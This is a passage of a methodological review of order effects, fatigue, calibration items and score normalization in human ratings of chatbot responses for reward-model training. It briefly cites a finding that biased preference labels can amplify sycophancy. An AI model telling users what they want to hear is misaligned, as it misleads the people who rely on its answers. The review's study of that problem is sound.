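Limiting the number of responses per session therefore does little to reduce fatigue unless the responses are similar in length. Developers who want to prevent fatigue should probably limit reading time or word count. But none of these studies shows whether fatigue depends on minutes or on items. If it depends on minutes, 15 long responses could tire a participant more than hundreds of tweets, but if it comes mainly from monotony, 50 varied responses might be easier than 50 similar tweets.

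In a fifth version of Beck and colleagues' task, annotators answered both questions on one screen, so they saw 50 screens instead of 100, and the decline was about the same. Beck and colleagues conclude that the number of tweets matters more than the number of screens. But annotators also had the same amount of different text to read, so an effect of reading could explain the result just as well.

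Studies of longer work periods suggest that performance declines with time spent reading. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 radiology reports in which, over the working day, trainees' drafts became less similar to the final versions that senior staff had reviewed, with a partial recovery around lunch. Time of day can affect performance for other reasons, such as a change in the incoming cases, but the recovery is still a reason to think that breaks help.

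The difficulty of each item may matter as well as its length. The nine annotators in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) reported over 60% less exhaustion when a language model supplied labels and explanations, but they also finished in half the time or less, so the shorter task may explain the difference. Henley and Piorkowski's ten participants reported lower mental effort with an interface that displayed the labelling rules, even though it did not shorten the task. Both results are self-reported, and neither study measured whether the labels drifted less.

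A steady pace is only weak evidence that an annotator isn't fatigued. Agreement among the Setswana annotators fell sharply while their speed barely changed. The story study tracked each person's pace and kept the ratings of a very fast annotator, partly because that pace stayed steady throughout. As a more useful check, it also recalculated the overall result without each annotator in turn and found that the fast one had not skewed it.

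Fatigue could also affect ratings of long responses more than ratings of short ones, which would distort comparisons even between responses that a participant rates one after the other. Suppose a careful reader would give a long answer 70 points, minus 15 for an error in its last paragraph, and a short answer 60. A fresh participant reads to the end and prefers the short answer by 5 points. A tired one stops halfway, misses the error and prefers the long answer by 10. A participant who is tired of reading might instead mark the long answer down for its length. None of the studies above tests for either bias. Researchers could test for both by giving the same two answers to some participants early in the session and to others late.

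## Whether randomizing the order is enough

Showing the same response early to some participants and late to others measures score shifts, and it is also the most common remedy for them. If each participant sees a different random order, the shifts vary between participants and largely cancel when a developer averages the ratings. Individual ratings are still shifted, because every response still follows another one and has a place in the session.

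### Separate orders and one shared order

Suppose participant *i* gives a response the score

$$s_i = q + b_i + e_i$$

where *q* is the response's quality, $b_i$ is the shift that comes from the order, and $e_i$ is ordinary noise. Call the variance of the shift *u* and the variance of the noise *v*. If *n* participants each get a separate random order, their shifts are independent, and the variance of their average score is

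$$\frac{v + u}{n}$$

If they all see the same order, they also share the shift, and the variance is

$$u + \frac{v}{n}$$

Extra participants reduce only the second term. However many there are, the variance never falls below *u*.

Shuffling the items once is not enough. According to Mathur and colleagues, researchers who use crowd workers normally shuffle the items when they create a batch, then give every worker the same order. This is why averaging 15 workers removed only a third of the sequence effect in Mathur and colleagues' translation data. They recommend a separate order for each worker. They also warn that with a shared order, someone could inflate a translation system's score by always placing its output right after good translations.

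How much this matters depends on the size of *u*. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, found a way to measure it. They asked 50 people to rate the beauty of 75 varied photographs from 1 to 7, three times. One of the two repeat rounds kept the original order, and the other used a new one. A shift caused by the order should recur when the order is repeated, so it cancels out of the difference between a person's two ratings of a photograph. That difference has a variance of 2*v* when the order is the same and 2*v* + 2*u* when it is new.

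The variance of a repeated rating was 5.5% lower with the same order than with a new order, which implies that the order accounts for 5.5% of the variance. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from zero to 11%. When other participants rated how squashed 75 ellipses looked, the order accounted for 20% of the variance, with an interval from 14% to 26%. Pombo and colleagues suspect that order matters more for the ellipses because they resemble each other more, although the two experiments also asked different questions.

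The figure for price judgments is close to the one for photographs. In *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* (Matthews and Stewart, 2009), 25 people guessed the prices of 100 chairs, with a separate random order for each person. The true price explained 49% of the variance in a typical person's guesses, and the price and guess from the previous trial explained another 3.7%. With 100 trials, two irrelevant predictors would add about one percentage point by chance, so the real contribution is probably nearer 2.7%, or about 5% of the variance that the true price leaves unexplained.

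A session of answers to many different prompts is probably closer to the photographs and chairs. A session with a dozen answers to one prompt may be closer to the ellipses, though even those answers differ from each other in more ways than ellipses do. The table shows the variance of an average score as a percentage of the variance of one rating, with *u* at either 5% or 20% of that variance:

| Ratings averaged | Separate orders | Shared order, *u* = 5% | Shared order, *u* = 20% |
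|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| 25 | 4.0% | 8.8% | 23.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 5% | 20% |

If *u* is 5%, the average rating from participants who share an order can't be more precise than the average from 20 participants with separate orders, however many participants share the order. If *u* is 20%, the limit is five. If the participants in *Artificial Hivemind* shared an order, the average of their 25 ratings of each response would be about as precise as the average of 11 ratings with separate orders if *u* is 5%, and of about four if *u* is 20%.

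These figures probably exaggerate the harm of a shared order. Participants react differently to the previous item, and part of the shift depends on the score they gave it, including any error in that score. These differences between participants average out even when everyone sees the same order.

### When each response gets one rating

Preference datasets often contain a single judgment of each pair, so there are no repeated judgments to average. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual training pipeline rests on the assumption that one annotation per pair is enough.

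If two responses differ in true quality by 0.30 standard deviations, and the noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1, a single participant scores the better response higher 61.8% of the time. If the better response follows a poor one and the worse response follows an excellent one, assimilation of 0.18 standard deviations, as in the translation data from Mathur and colleagues, reduces the difference to 0.12, and the participant scores the better response higher only 54.8% of the time. If the preceding responses are swapped, the difference grows to 0.48 and the figure rises to 68.4%.

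| Shift | One participant | Average of 15 participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 87.7% |
| 0.18 against the better response, same for everyone | 54.8% | 67.9% |
| 0.18 in its favour, same for everyone | 68.4% | 96.8% |
| 0.18 either way at random, separately for each participant | 61.6% | 87.4% |

The table supports randomizing the order rather than giving every participant the same one. When the shift is equally likely to help or hurt the better response (last row), the loss is only 0.2 percentage points with one participant and 0.3 with fifteen. With a shared order (second row), fifteen participants do little better than a single participant with no shift.

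When all participants see the same order, a shift larger than the true difference is even worse, because adding participants makes the wrong result more likely. If two responses differ by only 0.10 and everyone's scores shift by 0.18 against the better one, a single participant ranks the pair correctly 46.8% of the time, while the average of 15 participants' scores does so only 37.8% of the time.

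Whether one randomized rating per response is enough therefore depends on how the developer uses it. A developer comparing two particular responses cannot tell whether the shift helped or hurt, so the chance of correctly identifying the better one could be anywhere from 54.8% to 68.4%. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, and random shifts in one pair tend to offset those in another, so the average of 61.6% is more relevant for training.

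### Shifts that remain in every order

Randomization removes a shift from the average only if the shift is as likely to help a response as to hurt it, and some shifts always go the same way. In the earlier example, a tired reader gave a long answer 70 points instead of the 55 it deserved, which put it ahead of a short answer worth 60. If each participant gets a separate random order and half of them are tired when they reach the long answer, its average score is 62.5, which is still higher than the short answer's. The long answer comes out ahead whenever more than a third of participants are tired when they rate it. Shorter sessions are a better remedy, because randomizing the order only spreads this error evenly among responses of the same length.

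Shuffling the responses also doesn't change the mix of responses in a session, and the mix can affect ratings. In *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of sweetness intensity* (Schifferstein and Frijters, 1992), 24 students each tasted 50 sugar solutions in random order. In one group, 11 of every 25 samples had the lowest of five concentrations and one had the highest. In the other group, these numbers were reversed. Students rated the same solution as sweeter when most of the others were weak, as range-frequency theory predicts. This happened on both a seven-point scale and a continuous line, even though everyone had first tasted plain water and a very sweet solution as examples of the two ends of the scale.

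Developers can also randomize the mix by drawing a different set of responses for each participant. This turns the mix's effect into noise too, but the noise can be large. Suppose a response is exactly average for the pool it comes from, and each session combines it with 14 others drawn at random. In 18% of sessions, at most four or at least ten of the others will be worse. Range-frequency theory with equal weights predicts that the response's rating on a five-point scale will be 0.9 points higher with ten worse responses than with four, if the range stays the same. Actual shifts tend to be smaller, but they still add a lot of noise to a single rating.

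Giving every session a similar mix of responses avoids most of the bias that arises when sessions differ in content, and so makes scores from different sessions more comparable. A developer who compares several chatbots can put the same number of responses from each into every session. If a pilot or an automatic metric has already produced rough quality scores, the developer can also sort the responses into quality levels and draw equally from each level. Balancing matters less for comparing two responses within the same session, because the mix alone cannot reverse their order.

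Context still affects ratings when sessions are balanced. If every session contains two outstanding responses, they lower the scores of the other responses, and the developer can't detect this by comparing sessions.

### Balanced orders

Random orders are balanced only on average, and a small study can easily end up with an uneven set. If four participants each rate the same four responses in a random order, there is a 32% chance that a particular response never directly follows a particular other one. A Williams square fixes this by choosing the orders in advance. For four items, the orders are:

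- 1, 2, 4, 3
- 2, 3, 1, 4
- 3, 4, 2, 1
- 4, 1, 3, 2

Each response appears once in every position, so steady drift affects all four equally. Each response also directly follows every other response once. Response 3, for example, follows response 4 in the first order, response 2 in the second and response 1 in the fourth, and comes first in the third.

The square doesn't quite remove the effect of the previous item, because no response ever follows itself. The best response therefore has slightly worse predecessors than the others do, and the worst has slightly better ones. Suppose each score moves towards the quality of the previous response by a fraction *c* of its value. Averaged over the four orders, the difference between responses *i* and *j* is

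$$\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}_j = (q_i - q_j)\left(1 - \frac{c}{4}\right)$$

When *c* is 0.2, all the gaps shrink by 5%. Under contrast, *c* is negative and the gaps widen. Either way, the responses stay in the right order, which matters most for preference pairs. Random orders give the same result on average, but the square gives it with only four participants.

This design balances only the immediately preceding item. In the four orders above, responses 1 and 3 are never two places apart, while responses 1 and 4 are twice. This imbalance would matter if effects lasted for several items, but in the price experiments Matthews and Stewart found no consistent effect from two trials back. Some numbers of items have no such square. With three items, a developer needs all six possible orders to achieve the same balance.

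A full square for 60 responses would require 60 participants, each rating all 60. It is more practical to have the numbers in the square stand for chatbots and divide the session into blocks of four responses, one from each chatbot. Successive blocks then cycle through the orders in the square. Within the blocks, each chatbot follows each of the others equally often, even if every response gets only one rating. This protects the chatbots' average scores, but the score of a single response still depends on what came before it.

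### Keeping answers to one prompt together

Simple shuffling scatters the answers to the same prompt across the session, so a participant has to reread the prompt each time and may become stricter between answers. Placing the answers one after another avoids both problems, but the participant then judges each answer in the context of the previous one.

Suppose two good answers to a prompt are worth 80 and 78 points in a session with an average of 50. A participant who shows contrast takes off 10% of the amount by which the previous response exceeds that average. If an average response precedes the pair, the results are:

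| Order | Answer worth 80 | Answer worth 78 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer first | 80.0 | 75.0 | Better answer wins by 5.0 |
| Worse answer first | 77.2 | 78.0 | Worse answer wins by 0.8 |

The first answer gains an advantage because both answers are good. If both were poor, the second would gain the advantage instead. Averaged over the two orders, the better answer wins by 2.1 points, close to the true difference of 2. A developer who keeps answers together should therefore randomize which chatbot's answer comes first.

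If a few unrelated responses separate the two answers, neither directly affects the other's score. Each follows a different response, so their shifts are unrelated, and there is little time for drift. The results for ellipses and photographs are another reason to separate similar items, since order seems to matter more when items are alike. Separating the answers adds reading, though, which could cause fatigue when prompts are long. A gap of a few responses seems a reasonable compromise for short prompts, but for long ones it is probably better to keep the answers together and vary their order.

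### Longer pauses between items

If the previous response affects the next score because it is still fresh in the participant's mind, a pause might weaken the effect. In a second experiment by Schifferstein and Frijters, a 50-second pause between tastings did not eliminate it. Thirty participants tasted five sugar solutions ten times each in random order, rinsed their mouths with water each time, and marked the sweetness of each on a 150-millimetre line.

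Participants rated a solution less sweet than usual if the one before it was sweet, and sweeter than usual if the one before it was weak. The solution two tastings earlier had no effect. As in the experiments with faces, a higher previous rating raised the next one. This partly cancelled the effect of the previous solution, leaving a small contrast effect overall.

Every tasting came 50 seconds after the last, so the experiment cannot show whether the pause weakened the effect. Contrast between tastes could also come from the tongue adapting to sugar, although the rinsing was meant to prevent this. Reading has no equivalent to that adaptation.

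The result still suggests that pauses are a poor use of participants' time. Many sessions already have a minute or more between ratings because participants are reading long chatbot responses. Adding 50 seconds between responses would lengthen a 50-response session by 41 minutes. Showing an unrelated response would fill the same time and also give the participant a different previous response to compare with.

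### What label errors do to reward models

If randomization turns score shifts into noise, a developer still needs to know how much noise a reward model can tolerate. Wu tested this as part of a study of choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty participants on Prolific each chose the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. In four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not object to 91% of these switches.

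This shows that people often don't notice when someone else reverses their preference, but not that the order of a session would reverse it. The more relevant experiment used HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. He trained two reward models on each version, a smaller one based on the language model DeBERTa and a larger one based on Gemma, and compared them with models trained on the original labels.

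With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy on 8,552 test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrank at much lower swap rates. Wu estimates that the gap halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

A shrinking gap is partly what the Bradley-Terry model should produce, though Wu treats this contrast as a hidden failure. If 90% of people prefer response A, the correct gap in reward is 2.20. After random swaps in 18.75% of labels, A wins only 75% of the time, and the gap that best fits the data is 1.10. The smaller gap correctly reflects the less reliable labels, and the model still ranks A higher. In theory, the gap should halve by the time 25% of labels are randomly swapped. The higher figure for Gemma therefore depends on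 something else as well, such as how the model was trained or how Wu fitted the curve.

The swaps changed individual rankings. With 10% swapped, the DeBERTa model disagreed with the original model on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps may not have caused all of these changes.

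In the earlier illustration, a shift of 0.18 that is equally likely to help or hurt the better response lowers the share of correct pairs from 61.8% to 61.6%. Randomly swapping about 0.8% of the labels would have the same effect. Wu's lowest swap rate was more than ten times as high, and it lowered accuracy by less than a point. Sequence effects should therefore do very little harm to a reward model if the order is random and the effects are no larger than in the translation data.

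A shift that always goes against the better response lowers the share of correct pairs to 54.8%, which is equivalent to randomly swapping 30% of the labels. When the shift is larger than the true difference in quality, most of the labels are wrong, and training a reward model on more of them will reinforce the wrong ranking.

Wu also tested errors that were not spread evenly, swapping either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preferences changed in 40% of test pairs with the close pairs swapped, 23% with the clear pairs swapped, and 20% with random swaps.

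This matters because sequence effects also mainly reverse close pairs. But Wu reversed the label on every close pair, whereas random order would reverse some labels and correct others. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what happens when every close pair is mislabeled than to what happens in a typical shuffled session.

Neither version links the errors to a feature of the responses, though a badly arranged session could. If one chatbot's answers always come right after a weak competitor's, all its scores might rise, and the reward model could learn to favour that chatbot's style. Wu cites a 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, which found that biased labels can lead training to amplify sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Wu's experiments do not test this kind of bias, so the claim that it does more harm than random error depends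 on the mathematics.

Errors in a reward model also affect the responses it selects. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select the best, and scored the selections with the model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels were swapped, the selected responses scored no better than random ones, even though the selecting model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew. This test measures agreement with the original labels more than quality as people would see it, because the final scores also came from a reward model.

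Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held out from training. Random errors barely change this accuracy until they are very common. Errors from a shared order could even raise it, because the test labels contain the same shifts and a model that has learned them will match those labels more often. Developers can guard against this by collecting the test labels in separate random orders, ideally with several ratings per response, even if they can afford only one rating per response in the training set.

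## Whether calibration items can hold the scale steady

Randomizing the order spreads score shifts across responses, but it does not show how large they are in a particular session. Developers can use calibration items for that. These are responses that they place in a session on purpose, either because other participants rate them too or because the same participant will rate them again. There are four main uses:

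| Use | What it offers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up responses before scoring counts | A common first look at the range of quality | Whether participants keep the same scale later |
| Fixed anchors that stay in view | The same standard of comparison at every rating | Whether participants see the anchors in the same way |
| Shared responses in several sessions | The difference in severity and spread between sessions | Whether that difference is an error or a real opinion |
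| Hidden repeats within a session | Consistency and drift | What caused a change, or how two participants differ |

Warm-up responses mainly protect the first scores, because they give participants something to compare the first scored response with. But they do not keep the scale steady for the rest of the session. In Schifferstein and Frijters's experiment, the mix of solutions still changed the ratings even though participants had tasted both extremes first.

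### Linking two sessions

Shared responses let an analyst convert scores from one session to the scale of another. Suppose two shared responses score 2 and 6 in session A, and 3 and 5 in session B. The participant in B spread them over half as many points, so the conversion has to stretch B's scores:

$$x_A = 2 + \frac{6 - 2}{5 - 3}\,(x_B - 3)$$

A response that scored 4.5 in B becomes 5 on A's scale. Suppose the participant in B had given the second shared response 6 instead of 5. The slope would fall from 2 to 4/3 and the same 4.5 would become 4, so a one-point slip on one shared response would move another response's converted score by a full point.

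A simpler link adds the same number to every score. The shared responses average 4 in both sessions, so a score of 4.5 does not change. After the slip, they average 4.5 in session B, so the link subtracts half a point. The slip causes half as much error as before, but this link does not correct for the difference in spread.

More shared responses make both links steadier. In the table, half of the shared responses score 2 in A and 3 in B, and the other half score 6 in A and 5 in B, except for one that slips to 6 in B. The last column is a separate calculation for a 100-point scale. It gives the standard deviation of the error in a simple shift when every rating has a random error of 10 points.

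| Shared responses | What 4.5 in B becomes after one slip (5 without it) | Error in a simple shift, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 4.73 | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 4.86 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 4.94 | 2.0 points |

Two shared responses are too few. Even ten leave an error of 4.5 points, which is large next to the 7-point gap between the responses worth 62 and 55 in the earlier example. The error shifts every comparison between the two sessions in the same direction, so rating more new responses does not reduce it. Twenty shared responses would be a reasonable minimum for estimating a simple shift, but they would take up a third of a 60-response session and not fit in a 15-response one.

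The shared responses also have to cover the middle of the scale. If two sessions have the same worst and best responses, range-frequency theory predicts that those two will get the same scores in both sessions, even when a different mix of responses in between shifts the score of an average one. Linking the sessions through only the worst and best responses would not correct that shift.

If the calibration items all come at the start of every session, they won't capture any drift that follows. If they come early in one participant's session and late in another's, drift will look like a difference between the participants. Placing them at random points throughout each session avoids both problems.

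### Calibration sets in translation

The largest test of shared items comes from machine translation. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022), professional translators scored from 1 to 5 how well translations between English and 14 other languages preserved the meaning. Each language had its own evaluators, so a high average could mean good translations or lenient evaluators.

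All the evaluators could read English, however, so they also rated a calibration set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a human reference translation. The researchers chose pairs that covered the range of quality and whose scores earlier evaluators had agreed on, and they treated those scores as the consensus. If a group averaged 3.2 on the calibration set and the consensus was 3.0, the researchers subtracted 0.2 from that group's other scores.

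Some corrections were much larger. For translation into English, the raw averages put Slovenian 1.18 points above Bulgarian. But the corrections imply that the Slovenian evaluators also scored the shared English pairs 0.90 points higher than the Bulgarian evaluators did. After the adjustment, the gap was only 0.28 points.

Nobody knows the true scores, so Licht and colleagues compared the results with BLEU, an automatic metric that measures overlap with a reference translation. The correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.85. This is modest support, since they describe BLEU scores as "notoriously meaningless". However, they did score all the translations into English against the same reference sentences.

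They also tried a link with a second fixed point, the average score for human translations. It did slightly worse than the simple shift, with a correlation of 0.84, and it gave translations from Georgian an average of 0.90, which is below the bottom of the scale. This link assumes that human translations are equally good in every language. Where they are not, it stretches the scores by the wrong amount, much as the slipped score did in the example above.

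For the simple shift, Licht and colleagues assume that evaluators applied the same standard when comparing two English sentences in the calibration set as when comparing sentences in two languages in the main task. The method makes one correction for each language pair, so it cannot remove drift within a session. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large multilingual translation project, later used the same approach, again with 1,000 calibration items.

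Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined smaller sets from a 2022 translation competition. For each of six language pairs, 8 to 17 annotators scored the same 100 or so sentences in the same order on a slider from 0 to 100. Differences in the material therefore could not explain differences in their scores.

One annotator gave every sentence a score between 83 and 87. Stretching these scores to a standard deviation of 20 points would multiply each difference by about 26. Moving the slider by one point, which may be only six pixels, would then count as 26 points. Another annotator used just 13 different scores, nearly all close to the marks on the slider, and a linear link cannot recover distinctions that an annotator never recorded.

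Linking also assumes that people rank the shared items in roughly the same order. The median rank correlation between two annotators was 0.25 for English-to-Japanese translations and 0.14 for English-to-Chinese translations. When agreement is this low, linking can match two annotators' averages, but their scores for a particular sentence will still often conflict.

Knowles and Lo inspected the score distributions and found that most annotators kept using a similar range and pattern of scores in their later work. Researchers can therefore use a calibration set to find out early if someone has misunderstood the slider.

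The calibration set takes up a larger share of the work for people who rate less. It made up about 3% of the median English–Chinese annotator's work, 11% of the median English–Japanese annotator's, and a third for those who did the least. Knowles and Lo leave open how small a useful set could be.

### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats let researchers compare a participant's ratings of the same item, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5% to 8% of each annotator's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that judging one person's consistency reliably takes 15 to 20 repeats.

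A short session can't meet both recommendations. A session of 60 responses would include only three to five repeats, and a participant would have to rate about 190 responses to reach 15 repeats at a rate of 8%. Repeats spread over several sessions can measure someone's general consistency, but they are little help in measuring drift within any one session.

Suppose a participant becomes 10 points harsher over 60 responses, and each score has a random error of 10 points. If a response is repeated 20 places later, its expected score falls by only about 3 points. The average change across four such repeats has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to detect this drift reliably in one participant. With four repeats from each of 100 participants, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect drift that they share. Placing the two ratings of each response 40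 places apart would double the expected change and make it easier to detect.

Repeated items can also show how neighbouring items affect scores. In the translation competition, annotators scored some sentences both in their original document and in a copy where the organizers deliberately damaged other sentences. Knowles and Lo found that, on average, sentences before the first damaged one scored 0.26 points higher in the copy, while sentences after at least one damaged sentence scored 1.9 points lower. The difference was statistically significant overall but did not appear for English–Japanese.

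An analyst who used such repeats to measure drift could therefore mistake an effect of the preceding sentences for raters becoming more severe. In a document, a lower score may also be reasonable, because the sentences are supposed to fit together. Unrelated chatbot responses don't have to fit together, so a bad response could have less effect on the ratings of those near it. Randomizing the items around each repeat would keep this effect from looking like drift in the group average.

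### Anchors in listening tests

Audio researchers often give listeners a standard to compare against at every rating. In a MUSHRA test, a common method for judging sound quality, a listener hears a labelled reference clip and rates several versions of it together from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the reference and one or more anchors, typically the same clip with its high frequencies removed. According to *Macedonian Speech Synthesis for Assistive Technology Applications* (2022), the anchors calibrate the range so that small flaws do not lower the scores too much.

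Anchors do not stop the other samples from affecting the scores. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment that kept the anchors constant and varied the other samples. Scores still changed with the balance of better and worse samples. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because an anchor can fix an end of the range but not a sample's rank among the others.

Anchors also do not make different groups use the scale in the same way. In *ODAQ*, Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 240 audio clips from 26 expert listeners in Germany and the United States. Each listener had three practice trials, and every trial included the reference and two anchors. Listeners in the American laboratory still scored the anchors about 6 to 12 points higher than listeners in the German one did. Torcoli and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have understood the words on the scale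 differently.

The anchors exposed this difference, but shifting every American score by the same amount would not remove it. The gap was smaller for higher-quality clips, and the two laboratories agreed almost perfectly on clips with one kind of distortion, which leaves holes in the sound spectrum. Subtracting 6 to 12 points from all the American scores would have made the laboratories disagree about those clips.

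*MUSHRA-1S* (2025) offers better evidence that anchors can connect separate tests. Listeners rated audio codecs, which are programs that compress sound, one at a time alongside a reference and a poor-quality anchor. For three of the four codecs, average scores were within 1.4 points of those from a full test that compared all the codecs directly, though most of these differences were statistically significant. The fourth codec scored lower relative to two of the others than it had in the full test, and a repeat of the experiment confirmed this for one of the two.

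The quality of the anchor matters as well. In Hindi tests for *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), an anchor scored higher than all the synthetic voices, and the researchers concluded that its closeness to the reference had lowered the other scores. A poor anchor in Tamil tests seemed to have no effect. This comparison is weak because the language changed along with the anchor, but the researchers see merit in leaving anchors out. The test in *Comprehensive evaluation of statistical speech waveform synthesis* (2018) had no low anchor because it is very hard to make one that is certain to sound worse than every system.

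This problem is harder to solve for chatbot responses. An audio anchor is the same clip with a known defect, so listeners can compare the two in seconds. A chatbot anchor would have to be another answer to the same prompt, and participants would have to read it. Using one anchor for all prompts would save work, but participants would then be comparing answers on unrelated topics, such as a recipe and legal advice.

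Damaging a good response is the closest equivalent to filtering a clip, but the annotators Knowles and Lo studied scored most deliberately damaged translations close to zero, well below ordinary poor ones. Such items can catch someone who isn't reading, but they show little about how participants use the middle of the scale.

### Whose standard the items should set

Developers could also tell participants what score each calibration item deserves and correct them until they agree. Whether this improves the data depends on what the ratings are for.

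A common standard is most justified when an answer can be right or wrong. If a response gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a participant who rates its accuracy highly has made a mistake that training can prevent. Clear definitions also help when people read a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Averaging their scores would combine answers to three different questions.

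There is some evidence that clearer definitions raise agreement. Licht and colleagues defined each point on their scale by how much meaning a translation preserved, and gave examples. For translations into English, chance-corrected agreement was 0.43 on their scale and 0.34 on a general quality scale. For translations out of English, it was 0.67 and 0.52. But raters using their scale also answered a narrower question and, in this experiment, chose from four points instead of five, so the figures don't show how much the examples contributed.

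A common standard can hide what the public prefers, which a developer may want to know. Suppose half of the public rates a thorough answer at 80 and a short one at 50, while the other half rates the thorough answer at 40 and the short one at 80. The short answer has the higher average, 65 to 60. Now suppose everyone learns from the training examples to rate thorough answers at 80 and short ones at 50. Raters then agree perfectly and the thorough answer wins by 30 points, but the ratings reflect the developer's guideline instead of the public's preferences.

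Linking can have a similar effect without any training. Licht and colleagues' method treats evaluators who score above the consensus as too lenient. If one group really finds a certain kind of response less harmful than others do, this correction would erase that group's opinion. Shared responses show that two groups score differently, but the developer has to decide from other evidence whether to correct the difference.

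Knowles and Lo raise this concern about choosing annotators who agree with one another, which they warn could remove valid differences, such as those between dialects. They add that whether to keep such differences depends on the evaluation's purpose and on who will use the system. *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgments about how harmful prompts are, supports keeping some disagreement. Methods that accounted for the individual predicted people's ratings better than methods that relied on a consensus, so the differences were not all random error. However, its annotators were all based in the United States, and they judged prompts rather than chatbot responses.

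A compromise is to show all participants the range of quality without telling them what scores to give. They would begin with the same weak, average and strong responses, rate them by their own standards and receive no feedback. Knowles and Lo suggest that a calibration set could give annotators a common frame of reference for the quality to expect. They could not test whether it does, or whether annotators readjust when the quality changes later.

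The choice of examples can still influence participants. If all the strong warm-up responses are long, participants may learn to favour length without being told to. A developer can reduce this risk by including strong and weak responses of different lengths and styles. For public preferences, this compromise seems better than teaching scores. Examples with scores are easier to justify for accuracy and safety rules, which participants can rate separately from their preferences in the same session.

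### Removing inconsistent participants

Developers also use calibration items to decide whose ratings to keep. Torcoli and colleagues removed two of their original 28 listeners for scoring the hidden reference below 90 in more than 15% of trials. This rule is easy to defend because the hidden reference is identical to the labelled one, so a low score is plainly a mistake. For most chatbot responses, no score is so clearly wrong, and developers may be tempted to judge participants by their consistency instead.

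Ghafouri and colleagues examined what such a filter would do to the *PluriHarms* data, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out annotators with high inconsistency flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The result suggests that the choice of annotators can matter a great deal, but it depends on an unusual measure of inconsistency:

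$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as child harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. They calculated the ratio where a person had rated at least five prompts in a theme. A ratio of 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across prompts overall, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent.

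This measure does not use repeats, so careful judgment can count as inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about violence range from a question about a film to a request for help with an attack. One person rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 800. Another rates them all 90, which gives a variance of zero. If their ratings vary equally in general, the second person scores as more consistent, although the first may have read more carefully.

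The same weakness may explain another of their findings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. But someone who rates nearly everything on a serious topic close to 100 has little room to vary within that topic, so the ceiling of the scale could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. Because 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount.

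To test the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. Compared with sampling from everyone, the majority label changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. Any reduction in the pool will change some labels. For example, if 55 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, they will be in the minority in about 12% of randomly chosen halves. The researchers do not compare their results with random halves, so it is unclear how many of the changes come from consistency.

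Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure based on true repeats would still miss people who consistently apply the wrong criterion. They found that the ratios varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Responses that plainly fail are a safer basis for removing participants. In PRISM, some chatbot replies just repeated the user's message, and one participant scored such a reply at 91. A developer could include several responses like this as the equivalent of the hidden reference, and remove only participants who rate most of them highly. Reporting the findings with and without these participants would show how much removing them changed the results.

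## Whether to normalize scores within each session

Calibration items take up ratings that could have gone to new responses. Per-session normalization takes no extra time from participants, because an analyst rescales each session's scores afterwards using that session's statistics. It is widely used in studies of AI output, but it works only if sessions contain responses of similar quality.

### Four ways to rescale a session

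In the table, *s* is a score, $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the session's scores and *d* is their standard deviation.

| Method | Formula | What 5, 6, 7 and 1, 2, 3 both become |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | $s - \bar{s}$ | −1, 0, 1 |
| Z-score | $(s - \bar{s})/d$ | −1, 0, 1 |
| Min-max scaling | $(s - \min)/(\max - \min)$ | 0, 0.5, 1 |
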